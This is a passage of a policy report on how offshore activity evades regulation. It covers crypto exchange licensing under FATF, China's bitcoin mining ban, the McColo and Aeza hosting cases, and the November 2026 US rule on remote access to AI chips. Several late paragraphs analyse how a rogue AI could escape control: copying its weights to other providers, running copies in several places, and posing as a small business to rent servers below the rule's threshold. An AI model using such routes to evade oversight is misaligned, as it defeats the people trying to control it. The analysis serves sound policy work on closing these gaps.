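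Zhao's own position probably also mattered. He lived in the United Arab Emirates and could have stayed there, but he would have risked arrest on any trip abroad (Garantex's Aleksej Besciokov was later arrested in India). Zhao instead flew to Seattle to plead guilty. In return, Binance got a deal that the authorities had designed to keep it operating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023). The court documents do not explain why Binance agreed, so these reasons are inferred from what each side stood to gain.

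Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that any institution that wants the benefits of the US financial system must follow its rules, wherever it is located. She was describing enforcement through market access, in which a state gives foreign companies access to its customers, banks or currency only if they obey its rules. A company complies if that access is worth more than the cost of compliance. This method gave the US government little leverage over Garantex.

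### Where an exchange needs a licence

Most countries depend on common rules because exchanges can do without their markets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. It extended them to crypto firms in 2018 and added detailed requirements in 2019.

FATF requires each country to license or register the crypto firms incorporated there. A country may also require a licence from any firm that serves customers on its territory, which FATF calls the activity-based approach. Suppose an exchange is incorporated in the Seychelles and most of its customers are in Kenya. If both countries license only firms incorporated at home, the exchange doesn't need a Kenyan licence, and its Kenyan customers depend on supervisors in the Seychelles, who have less reason to care about them. Under the activity-based approach, the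 exchange needs a Kenyan licence too, even without an office there.

In March 2026 FATF published a study of offshore exchanges. FATF's web page introducing the study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026), states that 46 percent of jurisdictions take the activity-based approach. The full text, *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), shows that this figure represents 37 of the 80 jurisdictions that already had a licensing requirement. Those 37 make up only 23 percent of the 163 jurisdictions that answered the underlying 2025 survey.

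In the next survey, reported in FATF's July 2026 update, 39 of 114 jurisdictions (34 percent) licensed both local and offshore firms. Four more had rules only for offshore firms. The percentage fell because more jurisdictions were counted, while the number that license offshore firms rose slightly.

Countries that take this approach must still decide when a foreign firm is serving their market. In Argentina, an exchange must register if it uses a local web domain, has arrangements to receive residents' money, aims its services at residents, or earns more than 20 percent of its turnover from them. The European Union requires crypto firms to have an establishment and an authorisation in a member state, but exempts a foreign firm when the customer approaches it entirely on their own initiative. This exemption leaves room for dispute over whether the customer or the firm made the first approach.

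New Zealand's supervisor wrote to 20 offshore exchanges in 2025 to ask about their obligations there. Twelve argued that its rules did not apply to them because they had no physical presence in the country.

### Closing the routes to customers

When an exchange ignores a regulator, the regulator can turn to the local companies that connect the exchange to its customers. These chokepoints include banks, payment services, app stores and internet providers.

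Japan succeeded in bringing Binance's business with Japanese customers under local regulation. After a warning from the Japanese regulator, Binance bought a locally registered exchange and renamed it Binance Japan. Japanese customers had to move their accounts there and prove their identity again. By November 30, 2023, Binance had stopped letting them trade on its global site, and those who had not moved could only withdraw their money. In early 2025, Japan asked Apple and Google to remove the apps of other exchanges that had ignored its warnings.

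Britain has used similar methods with less cooperation from the exchanges. Only 24 of 150 firms answered a survey from its Financial Conduct Authority before new rules on crypto advertising took effect in October 2023. The regulator has since issued more than 2,300 alerts, had over 1,000 scam websites taken down and sent more than 60 removal requests to the app stores. It had sued one offshore exchange by the time of FATF's study. These numbers measure the regulator's effort, not how many British customers stopped using the exchanges.

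India shows why the local companies matter. In 2022 it introduced a 1 percent tax on crypto transfers, which Indian exchanges usually had to deduct from each trade. A significant share of trading then moved to unregistered exchanges abroad, according to analyses by regulated Indian firms, which had an interest in complaining about untaxed competitors. FATF gives no percentage, so the size of the shift is unknown. Many of the offshore exchanges still took deposits through India's domestic payment system and sent withdrawals to Indian bank accounts through registered exchanges. India has had 85 of their web addresses taken down, but it could put more pressure on them by cutting those payment links.

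Restricting local banks can also push customers abroad if nothing replaces the service. Nigeria barred its banks from dealing with crypto firms between 2021 and 2023, and users turned to offshore platforms. In 2025 it gave its securities regulator the power to license exchanges, including foreign ones that advertise to Nigerians. Banks can now check a firm's licence before opening an account for it.

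Regulators can restrict smaller exchanges by acting against the large ones they rely on. Garantex, like Suex, operated through accounts at Binance, according to FATF. Binance had let brokers open unlimited sub-accounts for customers it did not check, and in its settlement with FinCEN it agreed to stop opening anonymous sub-accounts. The US case against Binance therefore also closed a route for exchanges that US authorities could not reach directly.

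### FATF's lists and the rules nobody enforces

FATF puts pressure on governments by assessing their laws and publishing the results, since it cannot fine a country or withdraw an exchange's licence. Its grey list covers countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. Its black list covers the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks to business with them or, in extreme cases, to restrict it. Banks often become more cautious about grey-listed countries as well, so a listing can make payments and investment more expensive for an entire economy. This gives a government a reason to supervise an exchange even if its victims live elsewhere.

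The threat of being listed is weaker for failures on crypto alone, because the rules for crypto firms fall under one of FATF's 40 recommendations and a country that does badly on only one is unlikely to be listed. Governments must also agree on which countries to list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put it on either list at the time.

FATF also publishes a table of the steps taken by its members and by other jurisdictions with important crypto markets. These jurisdictions together account for about 97 percent of the world market, according to FATF (2026). Full compliance by this group would cover nearly all ordinary trading, but an exchange seeking lenient regulation would need only one country outside the group to provide it.

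Compliance is far from full. By April 2026 assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on the crypto standards, as FATF (2026) reports in its July update:

| Rating | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1% |
| Largely compliant | 51 | 34% |
| Partially compliant | 64 | 43% |
| Non-compliant | 33 | 22% |

The share of countries in the top two rating groups rose from 30 to 35 percent in a year. These ratings mainly measure whether a country has the required laws and powers, so a country can be rated well without using them.

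Evidence on enforcement comes mostly from a FATF survey of 205 jurisdictions, of which 147 responded. FATF did not verify their answers. Of the 130 that answered the questions on licensing, 95 required crypto firms to obtain a licence or register, but only 76 had ever licensed or registered one. Another 21 jurisdictions ban crypto firms completely, and 16 of these had acted against illegal operators, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. FATF writes in its summary that countries with bans have made no progress on enforcement, which does not fit its own figures. Decentralised services are even harder to supervise, because authorities often cannot identify who controls them.

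The largest gap between law and practice concerns the Travel Rule, which requires crypto firms to collect the names of a transfer's sender and recipient and pass them on. Of the 109 jurisdictions that reported on the rule, 91 have laws to apply it, but 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action. The rule also works poorly until the firms at both ends of a transfer apply it. Nigerian investigators in a large fraud case traced stolen money to several global exchanges in countries that had not fully adopted the rule. The transfers did not include names, and the exchanges and foreign authorities did not answer requests for them.

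## Bitcoin miners leaving China and web hosts under sanctions

A crypto exchange can move abroad quickly because it consists mostly of software, customer records and money. Computing also needs machines, electricity and a network connection. Two industries that depend on all three have faced crackdowns: bitcoin mining, which China banned in 2021, and bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents out server space and ignores complaints about what its customers do with it.

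### The ban of June 2021

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess at a number needed to complete the next block of transactions. The first miner to find it earns new bitcoin. Miners measure their guessing speed, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. A miner can work anywhere with cheap electricity and an internet connection.

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes how Chinese miners were already moving their machines each year from Xinjiang, where most power came from coal, to Sichuan, where the rainy season brought cheap hydropower. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent to 61.1 percent. Mining was also growing faster abroad, and China's share of the world total fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before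 the ban.

The world's hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021. This was close to China's share, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off at about the same time, as Rauchs (2021) argues in *Geographic shift*. The daily total reached its low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27. About six months later, on December 21, it was almost back to its old level at 193.64 EH/s, and it set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

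Part of the delay was shipping time. The total rose as containers of machines reached their new countries, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021). The table shows where the mining went. The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge centre, a university research group. Those for 2026 come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses a different method.

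| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The United States gained the most, helped by cheap power, space in existing facilities and favorable state laws. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky together had more than half of American mining at the end of 2021.

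Kazakhstan was a less secure refuge. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021, before repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Russia has cheap energy and a border with China, yet its hashrate fell by about a third between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge centre suggests that miners were wary of Russia's central bank, which wanted to ban mining. Russia has since become the second-largest mining country.

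The ban may also have increased pollution. The Cambridge centre cites research in the journal *Joule* suggesting that bitcoin's environmental footprint worsened after the ban. Miners who left China lost access to Sichuan's hydropower.

The recovery of the world total does not by itself give a leakage rate. In May 2021 China produced 70.9 EH/s, or 44 percent of the total, and the rest of the world produced about 90. By August the figure for the rest of the world had apparently risen to about 121. If the whole increase came from displaced Chinese mining, the leakage rate after two months was about 0.4. By January 2022, mining outside China had grown by about 58 EH/s since May, while mining in China was only about 31 EH/s lower. New machines must explain much of that growth, and some of them would have started up abroad even without a ban.

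### How the Cambridge centre locates miners

Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the rewards. A miner's machines connect to the pool's servers, so the pool can see their internet addresses and estimate which country they are in. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, each participating pool adds up its hashrate by country and sends the centre only the totals. The centre combines these figures and assumes that the rest of the network is spread across countries in the same way.

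The pools in the sample handled between 32 and 38 percent of the world's hashrate. Most were once headquartered in China, so the early figures may overstate China's share. The centre thinks the bias is limited because the pools' low fees also attracted many foreign miners.

Miners can also hide their location behind a VPN or another relay server. Germany and Ireland together appeared to hold about 9 percent of world mining in August 2021, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. A distant relay normally costs miners money because it slows the connection, and a miner who announces a block too late earns nothing for it. Miners who fear the police may use one despite the lost income.

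China's reported hashrate was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September. Nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. The centre thinks many miners had more likely kept working behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use relays inside China. If all 30 EH/s was already running in August, the centre's map placed about a quarter of the world's mining in the wrong countries that month. The reported American and Kazakh gains up to August may therefore be too high.

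The figure for the fall in the world total is more reliable, because analysts calculate it from how quickly the network finds blocks, wherever the miners are. Most machines in China probably stopped in June. It remains uncertain how many restarted abroad and how many restarted quietly at home.

### Covert mining since the ban

Underground miners in China spread their machines over many small sites and used off-grid electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* ends in January 2022, so later estimates come mainly from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners. Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools with information on machine sales and the software the machines run, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026).

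By this method, Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimates that China held 14.1 percent of world mining in the last quarter of 2025, or about 145 EH/s. Miners had returned to provinces such as Xinjiang for cheap electricity and surplus data centre space, according to a Reuters report relayed in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is lower, at about 115 EH/s.

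Philpot attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low bitcoin prices also drove miners out of business worldwide. But China's hashrate fell by about 21 percent from the end of 2025, compared with roughly 9 percent for the whole network, so enforcement may also have contributed.

Even the lower figure exceeds the 70.9 EH/s that China produced in the month before the ban. The two estimates use different methods, and newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so the industry may not have physically grown. But it is still large, since 115 EH/s needs about 2.9 gigawatts of power if the machines use 25 joules per trillion guesses, which is plausible for recent models. That much consumption is hard to hide from electricity suppliers, so some of them or some local officials presumably tolerate it.

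The ban reduced China's share of Bitcoin mining. At its old share of 44 percent, China would now have more than 400 EH/s. The ban also pushed mining out of public view, so the government can no longer easily count or tax it.

### McColo and the return of spam

McColo was a hosting company in California. Its customers included sellers of fake medicines, distributors of child sexual abuse images and the operators of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In 2008 botnets sent much of the world's spam, and McColo hosted several of the servers their owners used to control them.

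Complaints to McColo achieved little. The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on November 11, 2008. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that six major botnets lost contact with their control servers. The hijacked computers kept running but no longer received orders to send spam.

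Estimates of the immediate drop in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Some of the low ones probably came from companies that counted only spam that had passed their first filters, according to *Another one bytes the dust* by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers. Those filters already stopped most botnet spam, so its disappearance barely changed the companies' counts. Spamhaus counted all attempts to deliver spam and saw a drop of about 60 percent. Google (2009), which filtered email for businesses, saw a drop of 70 percent.

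To check the effect, Clayton compared email over seven weeks at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply while ordinary email stayed about the same. For some customers, the provider rejected email sent to addresses that did not exist. This rule had stopped up to 900,000 messages on some days, but only about 50,000 a day after spam fell. Blacklists of known senders also caught proportionately less, because the botnets that had stopped sending were the ones these simple methods caught best.

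Within days, on November 15, McColo found a reseller that linked it to the network of Telia, a European company. The botnets sent spam again until Telia ended the connection a few hours later. McColo still had its servers and customers, but it could not serve those customers without a network operator willing to carry its traffic.

The spammers recovered by moving to other hosts. Some control servers soon went to Russia, where Spamhaus believed many of their owners lived. The owners also had to infect new computers, because the old ones kept trying to reach McColo's addresses. By January 2009 spam had risen 156 percent since November, according to Google. If that rise is measured from the low, spam was back to about three quarters of its former level. In a later post, Google (2009) dated the full recovery to the second half of March, four months after the disconnection. eWeek reports that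 Symantec's MessageLabs put it in February.

Spam might have grown during those months anyway, so the return to the old volume doesn't prove that every spammer came back. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had fallen in 87 percent of the regions that sent it, although the total volume had recovered.

Later disconnections had less effect. Spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). The spammers had probably learned not to rely on a single host. Defenders responded by trying to take down the botnets themselves.

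### Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

Hosts in Russia are harder to disconnect because Russian networks and police seldom act on Western complaints. In 2025 Western governments turned to sanctions against these hosts, as they had with Russian exchanges.

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline the same week. Zservers' owners were out of reach in Russia, but some of their equipment, like Garantex's, was in a country where police could seize it.

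The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a web host based in St Petersburg, on July 1, 2025. Aeza then tried to keep operating through Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. According to the US Treasury, Aeza's managers used Hypercore to move Aeza's internet addresses and tried to hide their connection with the infrastructure. Such a transfer can be mostly paperwork. The servers may stay where they are while the records that other networks consult list a different company, and customers may hardly notice.

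On November 19 the three governments again acted together, sanctioning Media Land, another St Petersburg host that served ransomware gangs. The same day, the United States also sanctioned Hypercore, as well as companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of helping Aeza set up technical infrastructure. Hypercore's listing came less than five months after Aeza's, about the same interval as between Garantex's closure and the sanctions on Grinex.

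Joint sanctions matter because a host can rent servers in one country, register a company in another and buy its connection in a third. If only one of the three imposes sanctions, suppliers in the others may still be free to deal with the host. The sanctions still leave Russian data centres and networks available. There is also no public measure of their success like the daily spam count after McColo went offline. Ransomware gangs use many hosts, and many victims never report an attack, so a fall in attacks would be hard to trace to the loss of any one host.

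### Why servers were easier to replace than mines

The spammers at McColo needed relatively few control servers, since the hijacked computers sent the spam. A control server can be an ordinary machine that uses little power, and any host that accepts the customer can supply one. Miners had to ship heavy equipment and find sites with enough electricity to run it. This explains why spam could recover within two days of a disconnection, while the world's mining took months to recover.

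Miners were less vulnerable than web hosts to losing their network connection. A mining site sends and receives little data and can hide behind a relay. A web host must be reachable from outside, and only two companies connected McColo to the internet. Miners are more vulnerable to losing power. Iran's hashrate, for example, fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged its energy infrastructure.

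Reputation also matters more to a web host than to a bitcoin miner, because the bitcoin network accepts a valid block from anyone. A host needs a good reputation with the networks that carry its traffic, although its criminal customers value a record of ignoring complaints. Moving to a new company, as Aeza did, may restore access to those networks as long as they do not recognise the owner.

Companies that rent out AI chips, like bitcoin miners, need large amounts of electricity and specialised machines. Some miners are converting their sites to AI, and publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. But an AI data centre is harder to move. It costs $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, against $700,000 to $1 million for a mining site, according to CoinShares figures cited by Frances (2026) in *Bitcoin News Today*. Much AI work also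 requires almost continuous power, whereas a miner can shut down for a few hours and lose only the income from those hours. A country with frequent power cuts, as Kazakhstan had in 2021, would therefore suit displaced miners better than displaced AI companies.

For a customer, renting AI computing is more like web hosting than Bitcoin mining, because customers can switch providers by moving their data and opening a new account, without moving any chips. Copying a trillion-parameter model's weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. A rogue AI that lost one provider could resume work elsewhere the same day if it had kept a copy of its weights and another provider would accept it. If it already ran copies at several providers, cutting off one would not stop it.

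Ordinary servers are available almost everywhere, but servers with advanced AI chips are not. A rule that bound most owners of these chips would therefore leave a rogue AI fewer places to go than the spammers who used McColo had. The chips' owners could not quickly rebuild that capacity in a lenient country. However, an AI that needed only two servers could use existing spare capacity there, just as Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

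## Chinese companies renting restricted chips in Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years its rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. Companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips rented them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia.

### How the controls left rental open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tightened them in October 2023 to require a licence for suppliers anywhere in the world to send restricted chips to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). Chinese companies could no longer avoid the licence requirement by using foreign subsidiaries.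 But the rule did not expressly specify whether a chip in a Malaysian company's data centre was "for" a Chinese company that rented time on it.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier told cloud providers that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. In May 2025 the Trump administration also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

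Chip imports shifted toward Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips to China. But a provider that could apparently sell computing to Chinese customers legally had little reason to risk smuggling.

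### Rented servers and missing ones

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported the size of two such rentals. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew with 60 hard drives full of training data to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks, holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for the Shanghai company INF Tech to use. Both deals appeared lawful under the rules as BIS then enforced them.

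Megaspeed's business was larger, but much less about it is certain. The company began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips and allegedly let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China, according to a New York Times investigation that Shilov summarizes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips.

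Megaspeed got part of its financing from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had about $2.14 billion in assets at the end of that year. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

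Investigators in several countries are still trying to find the hardware. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's chips had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In Indonesia, police searched a Megaspeed site earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found no AI chips, only server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026) that most of the hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and much of it then to China. Both accounts can be true only if most of the chips either never entered Malaysia or passed through it unnoticed.

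Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request* notes that no public finding has established that the company broke US export rules.

The case shows how a rental business can provide cover for smuggling, whether or not Megaspeed smuggled anything. A data centre that rents out computing has a good reason to order thousands of chips, and an outsider can't tell from the order whether they will stay there. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced US chips since July 2025 but doesn't require one to import them, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to confirm that a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips in Shanghai was one it had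 delivered to a Malaysian customer a year earlier. Separately, Singapore has charged a company director over the purchase of 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware.

The US government was slow to act against Megaspeed. Its inquiry began in 2024, and the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list a month later, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The government added Megaspeed, Apex and five others to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, only on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

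### Attempts to identify the customer

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing to check who their customers are. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers above a threshold, which the government would adjust so that it covered only the developers of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim argued that rental is easier to control than sale because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a chip seller cannot take the chip back.

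In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even one renting a single server. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

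The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would give BIS clear authority to control the rental of chips through cloud services. BIS had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill had not become law when BIS acted.

The US also loosened its policy towards China in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. The conditions of sale, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to run strict KYC checks so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped.

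### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Commerce released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) dated its announcement a day earlier and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as disagreement within the government. By then, Megaspeed had become a national scandal, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia's board later reinstated the chief executive.

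The rule took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. The companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

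The trigger also covers indirect use. A German company might rent chips in Malaysia and use them to train a model for a Chinese company, or provide a Chinese company with a model that runs on them. The supplier would need a licence if it knew about this use and the computing exceeded the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need new contract terms that require customers to disclose who their own customers are (*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

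To stop suppliers from avoiding the requirement by not asking, BIS expects them to obtain details of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

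The rule also restricts chip shipments to five countries that BIS considers likely transit points: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips there, whatever their intended use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the supplier reports to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those involving only preapproved companies.

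Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but its preamble implies that their operators will need a licence after 90 days. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

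BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. By its reading, the 2023 rules required a licence whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. They are hard to reconcile with BIS's advice that its rules did not cover computing capacity.

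### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

*1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

A customer can use up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold, since 12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96. The table applies National Law Review's chip values to some of the cases above and assumes that the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each.

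| Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| Two such servers | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| The 72-chip rack found in Shanghai | 3,888,000 | 32% |
| The 300 servers in Malaysia | 37,996,800 | 317% |
| The 32 racks in Indonesia | 82,944,000 | 691% |

Both of the reported rentals would now need a licence. The threshold is also stricter than the limit Nvidia set earlier in November, which required data centre operators to get 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that limit, an operator with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

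However, the threshold limits only how many chips a customer uses at once, not how long the customer uses them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer with 757 similar chips would reach that total after five months.

A customer might also split its order between providers, because the threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones that share their work. Two unconnected providers could apparently each rent 757 chips to the same Chinese company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it is also unclear whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to separate restricted customers. If not, ten Chinese companies could each stay just below the limit in the same building.

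Splitting an order works poorly for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data over fast connections. It causes few problems when a company only wants to run finished models for its customers, since separate servers can answer separate requests.

### An unidentified AI as the customer

The rule would do little to stop a rogue AI from renting a few servers. A trillion-parameter model needs two, which is about 2 percent of the threshold. Even a much larger rental would need a licence only if the computing was for a company from one of the listed countries. An AI that posed as a small Canadian business could rent 10,000 chips without triggering the rule, if it could pay for them. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States.

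The rule could still help indirectly, because a data centre has to identify its customers before it can tell its chip supplier who owns them. Some operators may check everyone, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent even one server. Others may not check small customers, because it would take 95 anonymous customers with one eight-chip server each to exceed the threshold, even if all of them were secretly Chinese and the rule required the operator to add them together.

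The rule may also improve the records available to investigators after an incident. Suppliers now have to keep information on foreign data centres, and Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This information would help a government find the operators of large numbers of chips and ask them to look for suspicious customers, but it would not show what any particular server was running.

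A rule meant for rogue AIs would have to drop the nationality test and lower the threshold to about a hundredth of its current level. It would then cover many universities and start-ups that rent a single server. The 2024 proposal came closer because it had no minimum size, but it applied only to American providers and their resellers. Marketplaces of independent chip owners would be harder to regulate under either rule, since many of their suppliers own few chips.

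### Why a US rule binds a Malaysian data centre

US export law covers American goods wherever they go, and its foreign direct product rules can also cover foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. Nvidia's chips fall under these rules even though most are made in Taiwan. Putting them in a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them if a supplier knows the server is for a prohibited use.

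BIS applies this control to rentals by treating a change in how a chip is used as a transfer of the chip. For example, a Malaysian operator might lawfully import 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS regards that rental as a transfer within Malaysia that needs its permission, even though the chips stay in the same building. The same rule applies to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and took no part in importing them.

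American officials can't easily punish an operator in Malaysia, but they can block further chip shipments to it. After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). On November 30, eleven days after the rule took effect, Malaysia said it had told its data centres that use advanced chips to comply. Its trade minister also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer (KYC) records. The US Commerce Department has threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

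This gives the United States more leverage over Malaysia than it had over Kyrgyzstan, where the exchange Grinex was registered. Grinex's customers could use a rouble token that no American company controlled, but a Malaysian data centre has no comparable substitute for Nvidia's newest chips.

That advantage depends on the supply of new chips. An operator that already has all the chips it wants loses less by ignoring the rule, since the main penalty for existing rentals is "future export restrictions". The rule is meant to keep foreign factories from making advanced chips for Chinese designers, but the United States has far less practical control over chips made in China. If Chinese manufacturers make good enough chips and export them in quantity, foreign data centres could serve Chinese customers without American hardware.

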